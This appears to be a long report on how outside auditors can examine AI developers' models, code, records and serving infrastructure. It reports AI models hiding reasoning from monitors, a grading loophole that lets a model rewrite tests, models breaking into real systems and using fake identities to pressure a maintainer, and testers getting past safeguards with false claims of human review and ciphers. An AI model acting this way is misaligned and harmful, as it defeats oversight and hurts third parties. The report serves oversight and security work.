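Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the best earlier model tested, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, but they struggled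 to do so over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links improvements in basic training and some changes in model design to models getting better at reasoning without writing it down. The company expects models' written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring them as they grow more capable. An auditor who finds no mention of a test or a plan to deceive in a long chain of thought can therefore conclude less from it than a year ago. This strengthens the case for access to activations, even though the tools for reading them are still unreliable.

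### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

Activations were most useful in Anthropic's own audits when researchers could check their interpretations against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's real language were Russian. One prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

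This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data. They searched the data and found questions translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. An outside auditor could have formed the same suspicion from the activations, but would have needed the training data to confirm it.

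## What can an AI developer's code and internal records show?

Anthropic's researchers needed the training data to confirm why Claude answered English questions in Russian. Many other claims about AI also concern things outside the model, such as what the developer trained it on, which filters surround it, and how the company monitors its own use of it. Auditors can read the code to see what the developer programmed to happen, and logs, test results and transcripts to see what someone recorded as happening.

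### Six kinds of code

| Code | A claim it could settle | A claim it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline, which prepares data and trains the model | Every document passes through a filter for virology | The finished model knows no virology |
| Reward and grading code, which scores the model's answers during training | The score ignores the chain of thought | The model hasn't learned to cheat |
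| Serving software, which runs the model for customers | Free and paying users get the same weights | The model answers equally well in English and Swahili |
| System prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation | The prompt doesn't mention the company's products | The model doesn't favour those products |
| Safety filters | The filter blocks any reply that scores above 0.8 | The filter catches 99 per cent of dangerous replies |
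| Monitoring | The monitor checks every command that an AI agent runs inside the company | No agent has got past the monitor |

Even the claims in the middle column need separate proof that the company runs the code that the auditor read.

Grading code deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose the code that scores a programming task contains this line:

`reward = 1 if run_tests("/workspace/tests") == "passed" else 0`

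If the model can edit files in that folder, it can earn the point by rewriting the tests instead of fixing the program. An engineer could spot this loophole in minutes, whereas someone querying the finished model would have to catch it cheating. But the line doesn't show whether the model ever exploited the loophole. The auditor needs transcripts from training to find that out, and then tests of the finished model to see whether it cheats elsewhere.

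A filter can also work as written but miss messages that reach the model by another route. Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. These filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's risk report. An auditor who read only the filter's code would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the number of chats with the number of filter scores would have revealed that some chats were not filtered.

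System prompts can be wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. An auditor would have needed the network settings or traffic logs to notice the error.

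### Checking that data was left out of training

Suppose a developer claims that it excluded virology research from a model's training data. An auditor could start with the filter's code, which in this example searches each document for words from a list, such as "capsid" and "virion". Documents with none of these words go straight into the training set. A classifier checks the rest and removes those that are probably virology. If the list contains only English words, a virology paper in Chinese will get through. The auditor should also check whether the developer filtered the data for later stages of training, such as fine-tuning.

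The filter's logs should show how many documents went in and came out:

| Source | Documents in | Contained a listed word | Removed | Sent to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 900,000,000 | 4,500,000 | 360,000 | 899,640,000 |
| Scientific papers | 90,000,000 | 2,700,000 | 540,000 | 89,460,000 |
| Licensed textbooks | 10,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

The last row is suspicious because one web page in 200 contained a listed word, and at that rate the textbooks should have produced about 50,000 matches. The filter probably never ran on the textbooks. The auditor should also compare the 999.1 million documents sent to training with the number in the training program's log. If the log lists more, some data reached the model by another route.

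Next, the auditor reads a random sample of 3,000 documents from the training data. A sample with no virology in it is weak evidence that the filter works well, because virology was rare to begin with. The filter removed only 0.09 per cent of the documents. If these documents had stayed in, a sample of 3,000 would have included fewer than three of them on average, and about 7 per cent of such samples would have included none.

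An auditor would do better to compile a list of 200 virology papers without the developer's help and search for them in the data before and after filtering. If 160 of them are in the original collection and eight are still in the training set, the filter missed 5 per cent of them. The developer can run this search on its own machines while the auditor watches, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the data.

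Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model can't answer questions about virology. It might infer some answers from general biology or look them up online. To test whether it can, the auditor needs access to the model itself, preferably with permission to fine-tune it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Few real claims are as precise as this one. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. METR's reviews of Anthropic support this argument, since METR has mostly had to judge whether a long argument is coherent.

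Unpublished records have still affected outside reviews. For a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied an internal review, monitoring results and the questions from a staff survey. METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. In an updated review published later, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

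In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long appendix on how the company monitors its internal use of AI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the argument using the private version of the report.

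Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

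Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read Anthropic's account of its monitoring but did not see the logs or the monitoring code, so Anthropic chose which examples they saw, including the unflattering ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

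METR had much more access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

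| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Growth since October 2025 in an index that combines Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

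METR suggests that the figure in the last row is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The internal records mattered because Anthropic doesn't release all its models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which is the closest equivalent to a release date for an unreleased model.

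Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor with the same records might have reached a different figure.

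Alongside this assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. In the private report, however, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher factor plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

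METR could see this discrepancy by comparing the two versions and needed no technical secrets. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

### What the government testers found

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also described what the British and American institutes had found using the unprotected models and safeguard details mentioned earlier. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over that computer and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security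 Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

At Anthropic, the testers got past safeguards by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and by hiding harmful requests in ciphers. One attack was so general that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing that one flaw. Anthropic said deeper access helped the testers find subtler weaknesses. This is plausible because a tester who can see a filter's score for each attempt knows whether an attack is getting closer to succeeding. But the companies chose which findings to describe and had already dealt with many of them, and nobody ran the same tests without the extra access.

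Testing models without safeguards also carries risks. In 2026 the British institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off and internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, it used fake identities to pressure a software project's volunteer maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, and it no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

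### Who picks the records

The British institute ran those tests itself, so it had its own transcripts. Auditors who rely on a developer's records usually see only what the developer has found and decided to hand over.

Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how much a developer can miss without any bad intent. In July 2026, after an AI agent had searched about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested, it found a set that the agent had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The request led to this discovery before METR had read anything. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding these transcripts, but if it had been, METR would have seen the same incomplete set.

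Anthropic could decline individual requests during the November assessment, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR has conceded that its practices in 2025 would not have withstood a developer who tried to game the review. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels in which only the highest level rules out serious deception by the company, and they consider that level not yet feasible.

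An auditor can make selective disclosure harder by asking for a complete numbered list of records and then choosing at random which ones to read. If the developer has removed 5 per cent of the listed files, a random request for 60 of them will include at least one missing file about 95 per cent of the time. The developer could also leave files off the list, so the auditor should check it against a record kept for another purpose. If the computing bills cover 10,000 test runs and the list includes only 9,200, the developer needs to explain the other 800.

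An AI developer may have too much code for an auditor to read in full. If a developer had ten million lines and changed 1 per cent of them every working day, one person reading 150 lines an hour would need more than 30 years to read them all, and keeping up with the changes would take more than 80 full-time readers. An auditor therefore has to start from a claim and read only the code that bears on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about a filter could lapse as soon as anyone edits the filter's code.

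### Interviews

Staff may know things that no record shows, such as which test everyone has stopped trusting. An auditor can ask several people the same question separately and then request the document that would confirm their answers. This works badly if staff are guarded, as they may well be after the OpenAI dismissals.

Auditors also have reasons to be careful. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

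### AI tools that read for auditors

After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A random sample of one million would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of the four incidents. Anthropic used a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts. It then had Claude review those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 70 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

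This result is encouraging, but it rests on only four incidents, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of Claude models, which is a problem if the auditor is worried that the models share a flaw. An auditor could use another company's model, and could plant invented incidents in the logs before the search. If the search found 57 of 60 planted incidents, for example, the auditor could roughly estimate what share of real incidents of the same kind it would miss.

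AI tools could do similar work on code, for example by tracing every route to the model and listing those that bypass a filter. This would help with gaps like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats, which are easy to describe but tedious to find. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse records too sensitive for auditors to read. The auditor would have to trust the summary, and the records could contain text that misleads the tool. A comment such as "security team has approved this exception" might cause the tool to skip the code it describes, much as false claims of human review got past Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

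## What can leak when auditors see the internals, and how can that be limited?

AI developers often object to deep access because an auditor could leak or misuse what they see. In three well-documented cases involving slot machines and voting systems, a public official either misused their access to protected software or gave outsiders access to it.

### Ron Harris and the inspectors' laptops

Agents of the Nevada Gaming Control Board used to connect laptops to slot machines in casinos to check that the machines worked properly. Harris, one of these agents, secretly wrote a program for the laptops. According to Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, when an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the program changed the machine's software so that a jackpot came up after someone bet a particular sequence of coins. Other agents could therefore have rigged machines without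 knowing it when they inspected them.

Harris's other method was predicting keno games. In December 1994 he and an accomplice won $10,000 in less than five minutes, but the $100,000 win in Atlantic City led to both men's arrest in January 1995. Nevada authorities arrested Harris again over the slot machines eleven months later, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors traced at least $42,000 in rigged jackpots, but said nobody knew how much he and his accomplices had taken.

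The slot machine fraud worked because the laptops could change the machines as well as read them. AI auditors who fine-tune or steer a model also change it, so they should work on a copy that no customer uses.

### Mesa County and Coffee County

In May 2021 Colorado officials installed new voting software in Mesa County, and only authorised staff could attend. The county clerk, Tina Peters, brought in an outsider, Conan Hayes, who used another man's badge and posed as a county employee. *People v. Peters* (Colorado Court of Appeals, 2026) describes how Hayes copied the election server before and after the installation. Peters had ordered her deputy to turn off the room's security cameras.

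In PBS's *Tina Peters lawyers try to convince Colorado court to overturn conviction*, the state's lawyers argue that the copies included proprietary software from the manufacturer, Dominion. Someone also posted the system's passwords online. Mesa County District Court's *Order Re* (2021) records that the state then barred the county from using much of its equipment. Peters's lawyers said the partly redacted passwords posed no risk, and pointed out that similar passwords had accidentally been on a state website until 2024.

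A jury convicted Peters on seven of ten charges. In April 2026 the appeals court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentence, because the judge had partly based the old one on Peters's exercise of free speech. The governor then commuted her sentence, and she left prison on 1 June, as Riccardi (2026) reports in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*.

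The Coffee County copying was more extensive. *Declaration of Kevin Skoglund* (Skoglund, 2022), an expert declaration for plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting system, reconstructs it from security video and the copied files. On 7 January 2021, the county's election director let in four employees of a data forensics company. In about seven hours they copied the central election server, a ballot scanner, ballot-marking devices and 18 memory cards from other scanners. A non-profit run by the lawyer Sidney Powell paid $26,000 for the work, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Powell and another participant later pleaded guilty to related charges.

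At least ten people had received the files by June 2021, and the software later appeared online, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *GBI report highlights new players in Coffee County election breach*. The technicians had also copied the server without a write-blocker, a device that prevents changes to the disk being copied. They altered some data, and Skoglund could not determine whether they had changed anything else.

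Skoglund argues that nobody can regain control of the software, and that this raises the risk of attack for every county in Georgia and other states that use it. No one has shown that such an attack took place.

None of these leaks came from a private test laboratory that reviews source code. The cases show that the people in charge of a system can be as great a risk as its outside reviewers, though three cases are too few to show that laboratories never leak.

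### What an AI auditor could expose

The table lists what an auditor might expose, ranked by how much harm a leak could do. The ranking is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| What leaks | What someone could do with it | Can the developer repair the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model without filters or monitoring, and retrain it | No |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | Build better models, given enough computing power and skilled staff | No, but the advantage fades as others discover the same methods |
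| User data | Embarrass, defraud or blackmail the people concerned | No |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Get harmful help from the developer's own service | Often, by fixing the weakness |
| Architecture | Copy some design choices, or run stolen weights more easily | No, but it is of limited use alone |

Model weights are the first concern because a thief can use them almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The report estimated that running a leading model at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It also identified one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time had permanently leaked.

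Training methods are worth less to a thief who can't afford to train a model, but a competitor can apply a good method to every model it trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It describes some of these methods as more strategically valuable than any single model.

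Methods are also much easier to leak than weights, which fill terabytes. Some of the most important ideas in AI are simple enough to pass on in a casual conversation. An auditor who reads internal documents and talks to researchers will therefore probably remember more that a competitor would want than one who runs probes through an interface. Developers have mostly expanded access to documents and researchers, while treating access to activations as more dangerous.

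Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several AI companies could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. This is a real risk, but many of these secrets are already widely known inside the company, so half a dozen auditors would add little to the number of people who know them. Anthropic, for example, redacts its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to protect intellectual property and details of its defences, but gives the full version to all its full-time employees.

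User data is mostly at risk when an auditor reads real conversations. Auditors can write their own prompts to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but they need data about real use to learn how often customers ask for such help. Criminals could use knowledge of safeguards, and an auditor with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could misuse it directly. But the developer can withdraw an auditor's account and fix a leaked weakness, as OpenAI did within one business day with ChatGPT Agent.

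### What token probabilities and activations give away

Token probabilities have already exposed parts of commercial models. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used ordinary paid access to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models, up to a mathematical equivalence, for less than $20. They also worked out the width (the number of activations each layer passes on for every token) of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

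The result mattered because nobody had extracted such exact information from a commercial language model before. But the final layer is only one of many, and a model can't run on that layer alone. Sharing token probabilities could therefore expose some details of the architecture, but is very unlikely to expose the full weights.

Activations can reveal what a user wrote. In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in language models of the usual design, different prompts almost always produce different activations, and they recovered exact prompts from activations. The same year, Tian Dong and colleagues recovered most of a medical consultation of about 4,000 tokens from the middle layers of a Llama 3 model. Natural language autoencoders can also reveal the general theme of a prompt. A developer should therefore protect the activations produced by customers' conversations as carefully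 as the conversations themselves.

In principle, a large collection of activations could also help someone train an imitation of the model, because it shows what each layer did with its input. The risk therefore depends on how much data an auditor can take away, as well as what kind.

### A stolen slot machine program and stolen weights

Someone who steals a slot machine's program can look for ways to predict its prizes, but must still play on a machine that runs it. Casinos can watch for suspicious winnings and remove the machines, and the manufacturer can change the program. Colorado could likewise stop Mesa County from using the affected voting equipment.

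An AI developer can't do anything similar about stolen weights. A thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't update it, monitor it or switch it off. The thief can also retrain it. In small models, a few steps of fine-tuning restored most of the hazardous knowledge that researchers had tried to remove. The confidentiality rules for gambling laboratories may be adequate for a slot machine's code, but a leading model's weights need much stronger protection.

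RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. The first four are:

| Level | Attackers | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs for sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stored only on servers, with logs of sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
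| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

SL5 is for top-priority operations by the most capable states.

An auditor with internal access is an insider, and RAND points out that SL2 doesn't cover insiders. A developer therefore needs at least SL3 to protect its weights against a dishonest auditor, but it needs the same protection against its own employees.

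Outsiders can only estimate which level the companies have reached. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most leading developers were between completing SL2 and reaching SL3. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. It also mentions a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised people reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. If the report is right, outside partners' accounts are a weak point.

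When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also introduced stronger protection against the theft of model weights, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains. The third version of its safety policy requires protection against insiders and recommends SL4 for the whole industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

A company that has reached SL3 already has software that lets its staff work with the weights without copying them, and it could build an auditor's interface on top of that software. If a company's researchers can copy the weights freely, it has a serious security problem whether or not it admits auditors.

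### Working on the developer's premises

When auditors work in a developer's offices on the developer's computers, as METR's team does at Anthropic, the weights and documents can stay there. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, including reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. Developers can also give auditors only the access their task requires.

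These precautions protect weights much better than trade secrets, because they make it hard to take files away but an auditor can still remember a training method.

This arrangement makes auditors less independent. They may be unable to install their own tools, and the developer can see which files they open. Once their accounts expire, they can't return to the evidence if a reader disputes a finding. Auditors should therefore get the developer to agree beforehand to preserve the relevant model version, data and analysis code, and to let them back in for a specific dispute.

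### Running the analysis beside the model

With a hosted interface, the auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers and gets back only the results. NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provide this kind of access to open models. A researcher uses NNsight, a programming library, to write an experiment, such as one that reads the activations at a certain layer, changes them and records the new answer. NDIF, a service based at Northeastern University, runs the experiment on its own copy of a large model and returns the values the researcher asked to keep.

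Anyone can download the weights of these open models, so NDIF has much less to protect than a commercial developer. NDIF shows that researchers can study a model's internals in detail remotely, but not that such a service would withstand a determined thief.

The amount of data is a good reason to send the analysis to the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte activations per token. A single token then produces 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 2 MB.

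| What leaves the server | Per token | For a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's score | 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| Activations from one layer | 20 kB | 20 GB |
| Activations from all layers | 2 MB | 2 TB |

An auditor who downloaded all the activations from only 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each (a million tokens in total) would move about as much data as someone stealing a 2 TB file of weights. A security team that watches for unusually large transfers would struggle to tell the two apart.

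If the auditor takes only scores, the developer can set a strict limit on how much data leaves its systems. At 1 GB a day, the auditor could receive 250 million probe scores, enough for most audits, while a thief who got hold of the weights would need about five and a half years to send out 2 TB through the same connection. The limit would be useless for an auditor who wanted raw activations from every layer, because it would allow only 500 tokens a day.

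Some methods need so many activations that the auditor has to run them on the developer's machines anyway. In this example, training a sparse autoencoder on one layer's activations from a billion tokens would involve about 20 TB of data. The developer therefore has to give the auditor enough computing power as well as permission.

A hosted interface also brings new risks, because a dishonest auditor who can run any code with access to the weights could hide pieces of them in the results. At SL3, RAND therefore recommends that code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. A developer could follow this by offering fixed operations, such as training a probe, adding a steering pattern or fine-tuning a separate copy, and reviewing anything else by hand.

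Having the developer review custom code slows the auditor most when they try something new, which may be when an audit is most useful. The developer also learns what the auditor is looking for. The two sides could limit the delay by agreeing on a deadline for reviews, and the auditor could publish how many analyses the developer refused.

### Secure enclaves

When an auditor runs tests on the developer's servers, the developer can normally see them. This is a problem if the tests include secret questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them well. The questions may also be dangerous in themselves, so a government institute might not want to share detailed questions about biological weapons with a company.

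A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, can keep the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret from each other. Both sides load their data in encrypted form. The processor decrypts it inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed in advance to release. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in for a commercial one.

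Enclaves are still awkward to use. According to Charnock and colleagues, all parties have to be online at the same time, and the tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations. Surprising results are also harder to investigate. If the enclave returns only a score of 43 per cent, the auditor can't read the answers to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to help or misunderstood the format. The approved results should therefore include at least counts of refusals and formatting errors, and preferably some answers to harmless questions.

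The protection also depends on the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from recent Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer or its cloud provider has. An enclave is therefore a better defence against a remote thief or auditor than against whoever runs the data centre. An enclave can also help prove which program it ran.

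### Split teams, vetting and logs

A developer can also divide sensitive information among auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of it only to part of the team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this kind of separation the central principle for protecting know-how, because it reduces the number of people who understand the whole method.

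But auditors often need to combine information. If one person saw only the chats and another only the filter's records, neither would notice a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor chats. So at least one senior team member should be able to see everything relevant to a particular claim, even if nobody sees everything in the company.

Vetting can exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest or a history of leaking, but it wouldn't necessarily stop someone like Harris, who abused a job he already had. When the developer does the vetting, it can also keep out its critics. OpenAI's right to approve each member of Transluce's team could serve either purpose. In Nevada, the regulator rather than the manufacturer decides whether laboratory staff are suitable, which would be a better model for AI auditors if a government were willing to do the checks.

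Logs help to discourage leaks and trace them. They are much less useful when the people being monitored can switch them off, as Peters did with the cameras in Mesa County. RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware at SL4. But the developer can tell from a detailed log which problem the auditor is close to finding. An independent custodian could hold the log and open it only if someone suspected a leak, although the developer would then lose some of the live monitoring that could stop a theft in progress.

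### Does security rule out deep access?

There is a strong security argument against giving auditors their own copies of the weights. Every copy needs protection from criminals and foreign governments, and a small non-profit is unlikely to protect one as well as the developer can. If the weights leaked even once, the leak could not be undone. Few audits require auditors to have their own copy, since they can train probes, steer a model and fine-tune it on the developer's servers.

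The argument is much weaker against hosted white-box access, because the weights stay where they are. If 300 of a developer's employees already used such an interface, six auditors would add 2 per cent to the number of users. The auditors might be riskier than the average employee, because they also work for competitors or use less secure computers. But the developer can give them company laptops, watch for unusual requests and limit how much data they receive.

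Building and supervising the interface still takes time from security engineers, who may be scarce. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this burden but think developers can probably manage it, partly by following common standards and appointing one person to coordinate each audit. The burden is a reason to start with a few fixed operations and a few trusted auditors, but it doesn't justify refusing an auditor a probe's scores, which reveal far less about how the company builds its models than the documents and interviews developers already allow.

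## How can an auditor know that the model examined is the model in use?

Working through a developer's interface keeps the weights safe, but the auditor depends on the developer to run the right model and report the results truthfully. A dishonest developer could show the auditor one model and serve another. This could also happen by accident if an engineer copied the wrong file to some of the servers.

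To rule this out, an auditor has to establish three things. A gambling laboratory or inspector can check each of them with a compiler, a hash or a copy of the program:

| What the auditor needs to know | Slot machine | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The files are the real ones | The laboratory compiles the source code and compares hashes | Nobody can cheaply recreate the weights from the code |
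| The results came from those files | The laboratory runs its own copy | The developer's servers run the model and report the results |
| The public gets the same system | An inspector hashes the program in the casino | Users see only text from distant servers |

To recreate a model's weights, an auditor would have to repeat the whole training run at roughly the original cost. Even if the developer had been honest, small rounding differences would probably produce different weights, so the hashes wouldn't match. A hash can still identify the file the auditor tested, but it doesn't show that this is the model the developer sells.

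The weights are also only part of the service, which includes standing prompts, filters and routing rules that decide which model answers each message. To save money, a provider may also run a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed version has a different hash and may behave differently. In this case, however, the auditor can do something like a trusted build, by running the compression program on the approved weights and comparing the result with the file on the servers.

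### Detecting a substitute from its text

Most research on substituted models concerns companies that resell access to open models and could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways to detect such substitutions. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its compressed version, but accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a broad knowledge test and its compressed 8-bit version scored 77.8.

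Another test compares the overall distribution of replies with that of a trusted copy. It did no better than chance when only 20 per cent of replies came from a compressed model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test. The auditor calculates how surprising each reply would be if the approved model had written it. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 1 per cent scores 4.6, and a reply's score is the sum over its tokens. If a reply scores 162 when the model's own text would average 120 with a standard deviation of 12, the reply is 3.5 standard deviations above that average. The auditor counts the replies that are more than 3 standard deviations above average, after adjusting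 for the temperature that the provider seems to be using.

The experiments covered services selling two open models, the larger with 31 billion parameters. On 26 real services that appeared honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9 per cent of the time. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes of computing. The table gives the chance that 200 requests with ordinary settings will catch a provider that sells Qwen3.8-27B but answers some requests with another model.

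| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row matters most for AI audits, because a developer trying to mislead an auditor would probably use a model closely related to the approved one. The test isn't meant to detect 8-bit compression, which it treats as honest.

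Scoring the replies requires the approved model's weights. An auditor of a closed model could collect replies through ordinary customer accounts and score them through the developer's interface, but would then have to trust the developer's scores.

### Running the same reply again

An auditor who has the approved weights can also repeat the computation, but the result may not match. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always chose the highest-scoring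 token.

Their own method tolerates these differences. Many services choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the one with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor with the same seed gets the same numbers.

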